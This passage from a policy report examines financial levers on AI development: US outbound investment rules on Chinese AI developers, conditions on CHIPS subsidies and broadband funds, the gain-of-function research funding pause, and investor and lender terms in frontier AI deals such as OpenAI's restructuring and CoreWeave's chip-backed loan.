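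DeepSeek-V3 supports the first part of this explanation. Its developer reported results close to those of the best closed models of the time, yet the model was trained with only a third of the computation that would have triggered a ban. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of capable models each year. A developer can also improve a model after its main training run, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and it is unclear how much of that computation should count toward the total.

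But these arguments support lowering the threshold or adding a capability test, not barring Americans from investing in a Chinese company that makes invoice-sorting software. The case for a flat ban is mainly practical, because investors and officials would no longer have to estimate training computation from the developer's own figures.

They would instead have to decide what counts as development. Under the proposal, development includes work that "enhances or extends the capability" of somebody else's model, such as building an agent on top of it. A company is not a developer just because it uses an off-the-shelf system for purely internal, non-commercial purposes. A Chinese hospital chain that configures a chatbot for its staff might or might not count as a developer. Manus probably would, since it extended other companies' models in order to sell the result, but after its move to Singapore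 in 2025 an investor would still have to determine whether it had enough ties to China.

The proposal would exempt deals of up to $50,000 from reporting. It has no reporting category for AI, so the exemption would not help anyone investing in an AI developer.

### Less American money, and who replaced it

American investors used to be important to Chinese AI companies. A 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that Americans took part in 401 investments in these companies from 2015 to 2021. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money the companies raised. The Americans' own share was smaller, because the $40.2 billion includes money from other investors in the same deals.

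American venture investment in China across all sectors fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. Most of this fall came before Biden signed his order in August 2023 and more than two years before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused it directly.

There were also other causes. In 2021 the Chinese government cracked down on the country's internet companies and made it harder for them to list their shares in New York, which left foreign investors less sure of getting their money back. China's economy slowed, and interest rates rose in the United States. Congress was also investigating American venture firms. One of the best known, Sequoia, separated from its Chinese business in 2023.

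The prospect of a rule may have discouraged some investors before the rule existed. Start-up investments tie up money for years, so a fund has good reason to avoid a country if it expects its own government to forbid the next round soon. As with the nuclear aid laws, counting only what changed after the rule took effect could miss this. But nobody has separated the effect of an expected ban from everything else that went wrong in those years, and the later fall in investment would be smaller in any case because so little remained by then.

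Chinese state money replaced part of what foreigners withdrew. Stanford HAI estimates that government guidance funds had already invested $184 billion by 2023, and in January 2025 China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). Gulf investors also put money into Chinese AI. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu.

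The rule can lose most of its effect even when other finance only partly replaces American money. In the terms used earlier, the developer's loss is L − A, the value of American money less the value of the next-best finance. Suppose American backing is worth $100 million to a start-up and a state fund's backing is worth $80 million, because the fund is slower and wants the company to open an office in its province. If the rule makes American investors withdraw completely, the start-up loses $20 million in value, but it will probably still build its model.

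These numbers may overstate how well a state fund can replace American venture capital if the fund chooses companies for political reasons. An American venture firm can also introduce a founder to customers and recruits abroad. The Treasury wants to deny Chinese developers these benefits, which are difficult for a guidance fund to copy.

DeepSeek had never depended on American investors, so it did not need to replace them. When it trained V3, its money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by the same founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. China's large technology companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, can also pay for AI from their other businesses. An American investment ban therefore gives little leverage over any of these developers, who are among the most likely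 to train frontier models.

The rule probably matters most to young Chinese companies without a wealthy parent company, although they are further from the frontier. According to National Law Review's article on the AI prohibitions, the new proposal would also likely affect private and venture deals the most.

### Loans for data centres that Chinese companies use

Chinese developers can also use American chips without owning them, by renting computing time in a data centre outside China. A company in Malaysia might borrow from an American bank, buy chips legally and rent them to a Chinese developer to train a model. The bank would then have helped finance the training without investing in the developer.

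The outbound rule mostly does not cover this arrangement. The loan gives the bank no ownership-like rights, and the Malaysian company is not Chinese and might not develop AI itself. The proposed exception for bank lending would make this clearer.

Banks still face legal risk, because export law also applies to finance. It forbids anyone to finance goods they know were exported illegally, and the Commerce Department reminded banks of this in guidance published in October 2024. If the Malaysian company had obtained its chips by hiding who would use them, a bank that ignored the warning signs could be liable. The law on remote access is also less settled than the law on shipping chips. A data centre loan may last for years, so a tenant who was allowed at the start could be prohibited before the loan is repaid.

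The bank is poorly placed to watch for this. It can see the borrower's accounts, but the borrower's customers may be companies registered in Singapore with owners in China, and only the data centre's operator can see what they run on its machines. A bank could require the borrower to identify its customers and report changes, using the kind of covenant lenders already write to protect themselves.

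### Inward screening, Europe and China

Most governments that restrict investment for security reasons focus on money coming into the country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It studies one deal at a time and can approve it on conditions, such as keeping the foreign investor away from sensitive data, or recommend that the president block it. The outbound rule, Part 850, which lawyers nicknamed "reverse CFIUS", instead sets general categories, and the investor decides which one its deal belongs to.

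CFIUS has already limited who may fund American AI hardware. Prosperity7, the Saudi fund that later backed Zhipu, sold its shares in the American chip start-up Rain AI after the committee objected, according to press reports in 2023. CFIUS could in principle also review the Gulf investments now going into OpenAI and xAI, but it may address only security risks that arise from the foreign investor's involvement. It could demand that MGX get no access to a model's design, but it could not require OpenAI to test a model for longer, because the risk from insufficient testing would be the same if all the money were American.

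Governments can also use inward screening to attract investment. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the United States promised faster reviews to investors from allied countries if they avoided partnerships with American adversaries. A Gulf fund that wants to invest in both American and Chinese AI may have to choose, and the promise of access to American developers may influence it more than the threat of a fine.

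The European Union has no equivalent of the outbound rule. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad since 2021 in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, and report by the end of June 2026. These reviews collect evidence about whether a restriction is needed but don't stop any deals. On inward investment, EU legislators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to require every member state to screen foreign purchases in sensitive fields, including AI.

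Without a European rule, a Chinese start-up that loses an American investor can look for a German or French one. The COINS Act encourages the administration to persuade allies to adopt similar restrictions. The South Korean case suggests why that would help, since South Korea could take an American threat less seriously while it expected France and Canada to keep selling.

China also restricts foreign investment in its technology companies. It limits foreign ownership of some internet businesses, and since January 2021 it has reviewed foreign investments that could affect national security, including those in important information technology. Many Chinese companies have gotten around the ownership limits with contracts that give foreigners a share of the profits without direct ownership. The government has tolerated these contracts but can stop doing so.

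Both the American and Chinese governments questioned deals involving Manus. The American government asked whether Benchmark, an American firm, should have invested in the company. After that investment Manus moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment.

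### The case for the rule and the case against it

Supporters of these limits argue that it makes little sense to deny China advanced chips while helping to fund the companies that want them. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can", as KSAT reports. The evidence for this is strongest for start-ups, where an experienced investor can change how a company is run, and weaker for developers with a wealthy parent company.

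A further argument for the rule is that it does little economic harm to the United States. American investors can put their money elsewhere, and so few of them still fund Chinese AI that the rule mostly forbids what they had already stopped doing. This also limits its benefit, since blocking deals that investors would not have made does not slow Chinese developers. The rule would matter more if relations with China improved and investors wanted to return.

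Critics of the broad proposal have a good case that it would leave American officials knowing less about China's newer developers. Under Part 850, the Treasury learns about a reportable deal from an investor who has studied the company closely, and those reports would stop if all such deals became illegal. Compliance also costs money. Jason Chipman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that the rule would require "more substantial compliance programs". A small fund may avoid any Asian company that uses AI, including many that the Treasury has no interest in.

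It is also uncertain how firmly the government will apply the rule. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" and takes the proposal as a sign that competition with China will limit Trump's willingness to trade away security controls. That may be right, but the rule would let the government exempt a deal in the national interest, possibly on conditions. The United States and China are also still negotiating under a temporary truce that runs into January. Congress exempted Pakistan from a stricter law when that country became useful. The proposal could still change before it becomes final.

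The outbound rule does little to slow AI development worldwide, because it was written to slow a rival. An American fund barred from investing in a Beijing developer can still invest in a San Francisco one, and the rule places no conditions on the American company. If the rule works as intended, American developers get a longer lead. They might use it to test their models more carefully, but they could also use it to train larger ones. China's government might respond to the loss of foreign money by spending more of its own, in which case the rule would have sped up the programme it was meant to slow.

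## Conditions attached to public money

A government can influence domestic companies by attaching conditions to the money it gives them. The United States has used such conditions to discourage subsidised chip makers from expanding in China and to halt certain experiments on dangerous viruses. In December 2025 it threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome.

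### How governments write terms and recover money

In the United States, Congress approves the money and often writes the main conditions into law. An agency then sets the details by regulation and puts them into an award agreement, which the recipient signs. The recipient must report its progress, and auditors may inspect its accounts. Tax relief involves less bargaining, because any company that meets the legal conditions can claim it and the tax authority checks the claim later.

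If a recipient breaks the terms, the agency can hold back a payment, refuse to cover particular costs or end the award. It can also bar the recipient from federal funding for some years (debarment). Under the False Claims Act, a recipient that lied to get the money may owe up to three times what the government lost.

Some awards also allow a clawback, which lets the government demand back money it has already paid. This gives it leverage even after the last payment. If a $5 billion grant carries a ten-year clawback, the company could still have to repay $5 billion in the ninth year. By then, however, the company will have spent the money on a factory, and the government must be willing to take $5 billion from a company it chose to support.

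### Chip subsidies and expansion in China

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing in the United States and created a 25% tax credit for it, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Congress did not want recipients to take this support while building up production in China. According to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the programme, each recipient must therefore agree not to materially expand its chip production in any "foreign country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) for ten years after the award date. The tax credit carries a similar ten-year limit.

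The Commerce Department defined a "material" expansion as an increase of more than 5% in a plant's capacity through new production lines or cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. A plant that could process 100,000 silicon wafers a month could add room for 5,000 more. South Korea, whose companies Samsung and SK Hynix have large plants in China, asked unsuccessfully for a 10% limit. The limit applies to added space, so a company can still install better machines in an existing cleanroom.

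Legacy chips, which use older designs, face looser restrictions. The 10% limit described in Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Commerce Finalizes National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023) applies to existing legacy plants. A company may also build new legacy plants that mainly serve the local market (Crowell & Moring, 2023).

The first version of the regulation mistakenly defined material expansion as an addition to "an existing facility", which could suggest that a recipient was free to build an entirely new factory in China. The department corrected the definition in a Federal Register notice in December 2023. El Salvador's Bitcoin terms had a similar gap, since they did not mention donated coins, but the department could close its gap by changing its own regulation.

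A recipient must tell the department before it makes a significant deal to expand in one of these countries. If the department objects, the company has 45 days to prove it has dropped the plan. Under the final rule (Federal Register, 2023), a company that breaks the limit may have to repay its whole award, plus interest (Crowell & Moring). The same penalty applies to joint research or technology licensing with certain foreign organisations if the technology raises national security concerns.

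Full repayment strongly deters a company from exceeding the limit slightly. But it gives a company that has already exceeded the limit no further reason for restraint, because a 6% expansion and a 60% expansion carry the same maximum penalty. Like the IMF, officials may also hesitate to use such a large penalty for a small breach.

There appears to be no public case of the department recovering an award under these terms. The threat of recovery could be deterring violations, but since October 2022 export controls have also kept most American equipment for making advanced chips out of China. Companies that could not easily equip a new advanced plant there gave up little by promising not to build one.

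### The government becomes Intel's shareholder

In August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms for Intel, the largest recipient of CHIPS money. The government bought about 10% of the company, 433 million shares, for $8.9 billion. The money came from awards Intel had already won but not yet received, including $5.7 billion from its main CHIPS grant.

Intel announced that the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the board on most matters. The agreement also removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. An amended contract dropped the construction milestones Intel had needed to reach before each payment, but kept limits on share buybacks and on expansion in certain countries.

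Taxpayers gained a share in any recovery by Intel, which a grant would not have given them. But the government gave up much of its power over what Intel does, because it paid the money sooner and attached fewer conditions. Owning shares also makes it more expensive to punish Intel, since demanding a large repayment could lower the share price and reduce the value of the government's own stake.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

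In October 2014 the American government stopped funding a small field of gain-of-function research on viruses. Gain-of-function studies give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, and some make it more harmful or contagious so that scientists can learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape.

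Accidents at government laboratories strengthened that fear. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, cited them in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause applied to experiments that could make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

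The government refused all new funding for such experiments. It also stopped contract work already under way, but asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily, according to a question-and-answer document from HHS, the federal health department. Scientists who depended on NIH for their next grant had good reason to agree.

An agency head could exempt a project from the pause if it was urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half the projects therefore resumed before the pause ended, which suggests either that the original definition was too broad or that officials granted exemptions generously.

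The pause still delayed some researchers for years. Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he would pause further H5N1 transmission studies that had already been approved. He warned that continued pauses would slow work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, as Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research* reported, and HHS began to review risky proposals case by case. HHS approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier only in 2018, about four years after the pause began.

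Few other funders were willing to pay for this work, because the experiments need expensive high-security laboratories and produce nothing that a company can sell soon. In the earlier model's terms, the outside option was close to zero, so NIH had a lot of leverage even without a law against the research.

### Work the pause did not reach

The pause did not legally bind laboratories funded by a foundation, a company or another government. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that American officials could only encourage scientists there to stop as well.

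A 2022 dispute at Boston University shows how whether a condition applies can depend on who paid for the work. Scientists there combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus and tested the result on mice. NIH officials asked why the university had not consulted them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIH grants had only helped develop the tools. Grants for AI safety research have the same fungibility problem, because a laboratory with several funders can charge a disputed experiment to the most permissive one.

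Monitoring was also difficult when the work took place abroad. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, used an NIH grant to fund research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover the work, but added the condition that the scientists stop and tell NIH immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker than the original did. EcoHealth said it had reported the data. In January 2025, well after the experiment, HHS debarred the group for five years.

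In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that went further than the 2014 pause. It ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused such research in the United States until the government wrote a new policy. Funding recipients must certify that they do not take part in or fund such research in other countries, even when no federal money is involved. An institution whose researchers break the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

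These penalties can deter even research that the government does not fund. A university might be able to pay for a forbidden experiment itself, but doing so would risk its grants for cancer or diabetes research. The penalties have no effect on a private laboratory without federal grants. To address this gap, the order directs officials to propose ways to govern research that the government does not fund, including new legislation if needed.

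### Broadband money and state AI laws

The government has also used funding conditions to protect AI developers from regulation. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. In 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, rewrote the rules to favour cheaper bids. About $21 billion was left over.

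Trump's order of 11 December 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made this money depend on states' AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. As far as federal law allowed, states with a listed law were to lose their "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. The order also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state that had already passed such a law could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while receiving the money.

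Congress had considered the same idea a few months earlier, when a Senate proposal would have offered states $500 million in new broadband money if they stopped regulating AI for ten years. Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposed the proposal, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it would put all $42.45 billion of BEAD money at risk. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the proposal, said the condition would apply only to the new money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. The president was therefore claiming that an older broadband law gave him a power the Senate had just declined to create.

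### What courts allow

The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it allowed Congress to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The money must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the programme and not require the state to violate the Constitution. Congress also may not pressure a state so much that it has no real choice.

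In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found that the federal government had put too much pressure on states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. States that refused stood to lose all their existing Medicaid money, which came to more than 10% of a typical state's budget. This limit is unusual because it restricts how much leverage the government can use. The government may threaten a state only with a loss that the state could realistically choose to accept.

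The broadband threat is probably small enough to pass this test. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) calculates that West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, has about 2.8% of a year's budget at stake. He thinks the threat's main weakness lies in the broadband law, which never mentions AI. That law lets NTIA approve a state's spending plan if the plan is in the public interest and serves the law's purposes. The administration seems to reason that AI increases demand for fast internet, so laws that burden AI make the new networks less useful.

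McGrail replies that NTIA could use the same reasoning to punish a state for its cryptocurrency rules, since those also affect what people do online. He also points out that Congress fixed each state's share by formula and that courts expect Congress to state conditions on state funding unambiguously. McGrail is not neutral, since he works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which advocates AI safety rules. His argument from the text is still persuasive, and he concedes some points to the other side, for example that the law allows courts to overturn NTIA's decisions only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, so states might struggle to get a judge to consider their case.

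The constitutional limit on using funding conditions to pressure recipients protects states but not companies. Conditions on private recipients face other constitutional limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American charities declare their opposition to prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. Requiring an AI developer to test its models would be easier to defend than requiring it to endorse a policy.

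### A penalty without a list

The Commerce Department missed its 11 March 2026 deadline for the list of state laws, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). In early September, NTIA released some of the remaining money for another round of network construction but postponed the rules for other uses. Those rules would also have to name the states that lose money because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). At the end of September, senators from both parties were still asking for the rules.

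The delay has hurt states regardless of their AI laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that New Hampshire alone is waiting for nearly $200 million for non-deployment uses. The AI condition may not be the cause, since NTIA says it wants states to concentrate on construction first. But while every state is waiting, a state gains nothing by repealing an AI law.

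States have continued to pass AI laws. Illinois became the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). But in May 2026 Colorado replaced its law, which the executive order criticises by name, with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. The state was also facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Industry opposition and the lawsuits could explain the change without any threat to broadband money. As with the nuclear aid laws, the threat may also have deterred legislators from introducing bills.

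California has faced such a choice, though over internet rules rather than AI. The terms of its $1.4 billion BEAD grant would stop it enforcing some of those rules for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). California accepted the money in November but said it still wanted to enforce them, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). A recipient can thus take the money and then contest the condition, leaving the funder to decide whether to stop paying.

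The November 2026 elections made it less likely that Congress will save the broadband condition. Democrats won both chambers, and a Democratic author of the main House bill on frontier AI is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal standard, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What public money AI developers receive

Frontier developers get public money mostly through tax relief and contracts. More than thirty American states exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment. Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, gave up about $928 million this way in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's auditors. To qualify there, a company must normally invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. A 2025 federal tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost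 of new equipment in the year they start using it. Neither tax break depends on what models a company trains or how it tests them.

Federal agencies also buy AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Mondaq reports that in July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI in government-funded science. That sum is less than 1% of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, and AI companies will receive only part of it.

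Public loans have so far gone mainly to infrastructure around AI. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation, an electricity company, $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked the government to extend the chip tax credit to AI data centres and servers. Such a credit would be worth far more to developers than current research programmes, and it would be an obvious place for Congress to attach conditions.

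Some governments pay for models directly and attach conditions that push development forward. South Korea gave five teams access to publicly funded chips in 2025 and planned to eliminate the weakest at regular reviews. The teams had to build their models from scratch and approach the performance of the world's best models. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, the country's largest search company, because its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The government was willing to enforce the from-scratch requirement against a national champion partly because it had other teams to support.

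The European Union plans to help fund several AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It has proposed a €20 billion fund and expects private investors to contribute much of the money. The planned terms mainly concern European control of the centres and access for start-ups and researchers. A developer that trains a large model there must follow the EU's AI Act, as it would without a subsidy.

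The clearest US attempt to attach safety terms to public support was an order President Biden issued in January 2025, days before he left office. It told agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. Companies that built there would have had to meet strict security standards and help assess the national security risks of the models they developed on the site. Trump revoked the order that July and told agencies to offer large data-centre projects faster permits and financial support, without terms on model safety.

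### The case for asking more in return

The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik (2023) argue in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* that governments should ask companies for more in return for subsidies, because otherwise the public pays for risky investments while shareholders keep the gains. They sort conditions partly by what the company must do. A government can require a company to make the resulting product affordable and widely available, direct its work towards a public goal, share its profits, or reinvest them instead of paying them out.

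Each kind of condition could apply to an AI developer. In return for a subsidised data centre, a developer could give university researchers access to its models, let outside experts test a model before release, pay the government part of its profits above an agreed level, or spend a set share of them on safety research. The CHIPS programme used some of these conditions. Companies with grants above $150 million had to share profits that greatly exceeded their forecasts, and no recipient could spend its grant on share buybacks.

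Mazzucato and Rodrik also distinguish fixed conditions from those that government and company negotiate as they learn more. Negotiation suits AI because a test that is useful today may be too easy for next year's models. But the developer knows more about its models than the officials do, and can use that knowledge to argue for weaker terms. A fixed duty to admit outside testers, with negotiation only over which tests they run, would give the developer less opportunity to do this.

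The case for attaching conditions to public subsidies is strongest where a company clearly needs the subsidy. Many subsidies go to companies that would have invested anyway, so they give the government little leverage. Conditions might still be worth having in those cases, since the public would at least get something for its money.

### Companies that turn the money down

A company will refuse a subsidy if the terms cost more than the money is worth. OpenAI's revenue is about $3.3 billion a month. If waiting a month for a safety test cost it 5% of one month's revenue, or about $165 million, a $100 million grant would not persuade it to wait.

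In November 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave up about $738 million it had won from BEAD to provide satellite internet in rural areas. It did not want to accept the states' financial reporting requirements and default penalties, according to an NTIA official in Neenan's *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Starlink Giving Up All BEAD Money But Keeping Locations* (2026) puts the amount at about $636 million. Either amount is less than 1% of what SpaceX had raised on the stock market in June.

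SpaceX stayed in the programme, however. It offered to serve the same places without grant money and to accept minimum service standards and performance tests. In return, states that sign the new contract cannot use BEAD money to fund a competitor in those places. Critics cited in Neenan's *Fiber ISPs, Advocates Don't Like SpaceX's BEAD Deal* (2026) said this could leave rural customers dependent on one provider for up to 14 years. NTIA had refused to drop the financial terms earlier in the year, when SpaceX still wanted the grant.

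Defence contracts have led to a similar refusal over AI itself. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, even though it could lose its $200 million contract. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. In this case the government wanted fewer restrictions on the technology than the developer did, and Anthropic could refuse because it had plenty of other customers and investors.

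These refusals suggest that a government that wants companies to accept safety terms should attach them to something a rich company cannot buy elsewhere. SpaceX gave up cash but accepted performance tests in return for protection from subsidised competitors. An AI developer with $100 billion in the bank may ignore a grant but agree to outside testing in exchange for federal land or a faster connection to the electricity grid.

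## Conditions set by private investors and lenders

SpaceX could turn down a public grant because private investors had already given it far more. These investors also set terms, as do the banks and funds that lend for data centres. OpenAI reorganised itself under such terms in 2025. Most of the known terms in frontier AI deals reward a developer for growing, listing its shares or building faster.

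### What investors and lenders can demand

Investors in private companies negotiate their rights before they invest. Lenders do the same before they lend, but they expect repayment with interest and usually have no claim on the profits. The table lists the main rights each can obtain.

| Right | What the holder can force | What the holder cannot force |
|---|---|---|
| Staged payment | A choice between meeting a milestone and losing the next instalment | Anything after the last instalment |
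| Board seat | A hearing and a vote on major decisions | A decision that most other directors oppose |
| Veto | The company to drop a listed step, such as a sale or a new share class | The company to take a step it does not want |
| Information rights | Disclosure of accounts and budgets | A change of plan |
| Conversion terms | A switch from debt into shares, or sometimes back | Control, unless the shares carry enough votes |
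| Covenant | Negotiations, once the borrower breaks a promise | Obedience, if the borrower can repay and leave |
| Collateral | The sale of pledged assets | Repayment beyond their value, unless someone has guaranteed the loan |
| Event of default | Early repayment of the whole loan | Payment of money the borrower does not have |

A safety condition would most likely take the form of an investor's veto or a loan covenant. An investor could demand the right to veto the release of any model that had not passed an outside test, and a lender could require the borrower's models to pass the same test. Both would need information about what a model can do, which investors rarely ask for and which accounts and budgets do not show.

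Investors can also have influence without any of these rights. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. Almost the whole staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Semafor reported at the time that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment took the form of computing credits. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's continued cooperation. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had not named a dangerous model, so the episode is better evidence of investors' power than of how they would respond to a specific safety decision.

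### SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity and later put its business in a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, they reportedly obtained the right to turn their investment into debt if the company did not restructure within two years.

SoftBank's investment in OpenAI was much larger and came with a shorter deadline for restructuring. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, supplying $30 billion itself and finding other investors for the rest. OpenAI received the first $10 billion that spring. The remainder was due at the end of the year, but SoftBank could reduce its commitment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December.

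OpenAI could not meet this condition alone, because the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It completed a different restructuring on 28 October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. SoftBank paid its final $22.5 billion in December.

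The attorneys general obtained safety terms in return for not objecting. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

SoftBank's condition worked because it was easy to check, had a fixed date and required something OpenAI's management already wanted. It probably also gave the attorneys general more bargaining power, because they could cause delays, which became more dangerous for OpenAI with at least $10 billion at stake. The attorneys general secured the safety terms without supplying any money, while SoftBank used its leverage to obtain better shares.

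### Payments tied to listings, chips and gigawatts

Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI has a similar structure, with $35 billion depending on OpenAI either listing on the stock market or building artificial general intelligence. If OpenAI's directors postponed a listing to deal with a safety problem, they would also postpone the $35 billion, unless they could claim to have built artificial general intelligence. The second condition would therefore reward OpenAI for reaching the point where the most caution might be needed.

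Amazon also staged its investment in Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis on an investment site, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, including instalments that depend on milestones. Anthropic's commitment to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon runs until April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than three times the most that Amazon may invest.

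Chip suppliers have tied financing to data center construction. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia systems into service. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The companies never completed that plan, and Nvidia's $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares in 2026 appears to have replaced it. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs six gigawatts of AMD chips, and the later stages also require AMD's share price to reach set targets. Under such deals, a developer that builds more slowly receives the investment or shares later or not at all.

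The terms that companies have made public include little about safety. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to models built after artificial general intelligence "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase too vague to enforce without further definition. The same agreement required an independent panel to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. This mattered to the companies because some of Microsoft's commercial rights depended on the answer, rather than for safety reasons. Private contracts may contain stricter, undisclosed terms, but investors who had won a say over model releases would have some reason to advertise it, and none has.

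### What a loan for AI chips protects

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, borrows against its chips and its customers' promises to pay. Its *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed on 15 May, allows it to borrow up to $3.1 billion this way.

CoreWeave borrows through a subsidiary created for the purpose, which keeps this loan's chips and income apart from the rest of the business. A group of lenders provides the money, and the bank Morgan Stanley acts as their agent. The subsidiary uses the money to buy computing equipment and to fill a reserve account. It repays the lenders mainly from the rent its customers pay under long-term service contracts.

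The lenders' first concern is that the chips will lose value before the borrower has repaid the loan. The contract therefore includes schedules for the chips' depreciation and for paying down the loan. The lenders also receive reports on operations, construction and installation, and the contract provides for an approved technical adviser. The lenders can learn whether the machines exist and earn money, but this is very little of what a safety evaluator would need to know about the models.

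A borrower that refinanced to escape an unwelcome covenant would have to pay a charge for repaying early. In the first year, the charge compensates lenders for the interest they would lose. In the second year it is 2% of the amount repaid, or up to $62 million on the full loan, and in the third it is 1%. The charge also applies if lenders demand early repayment after a default.

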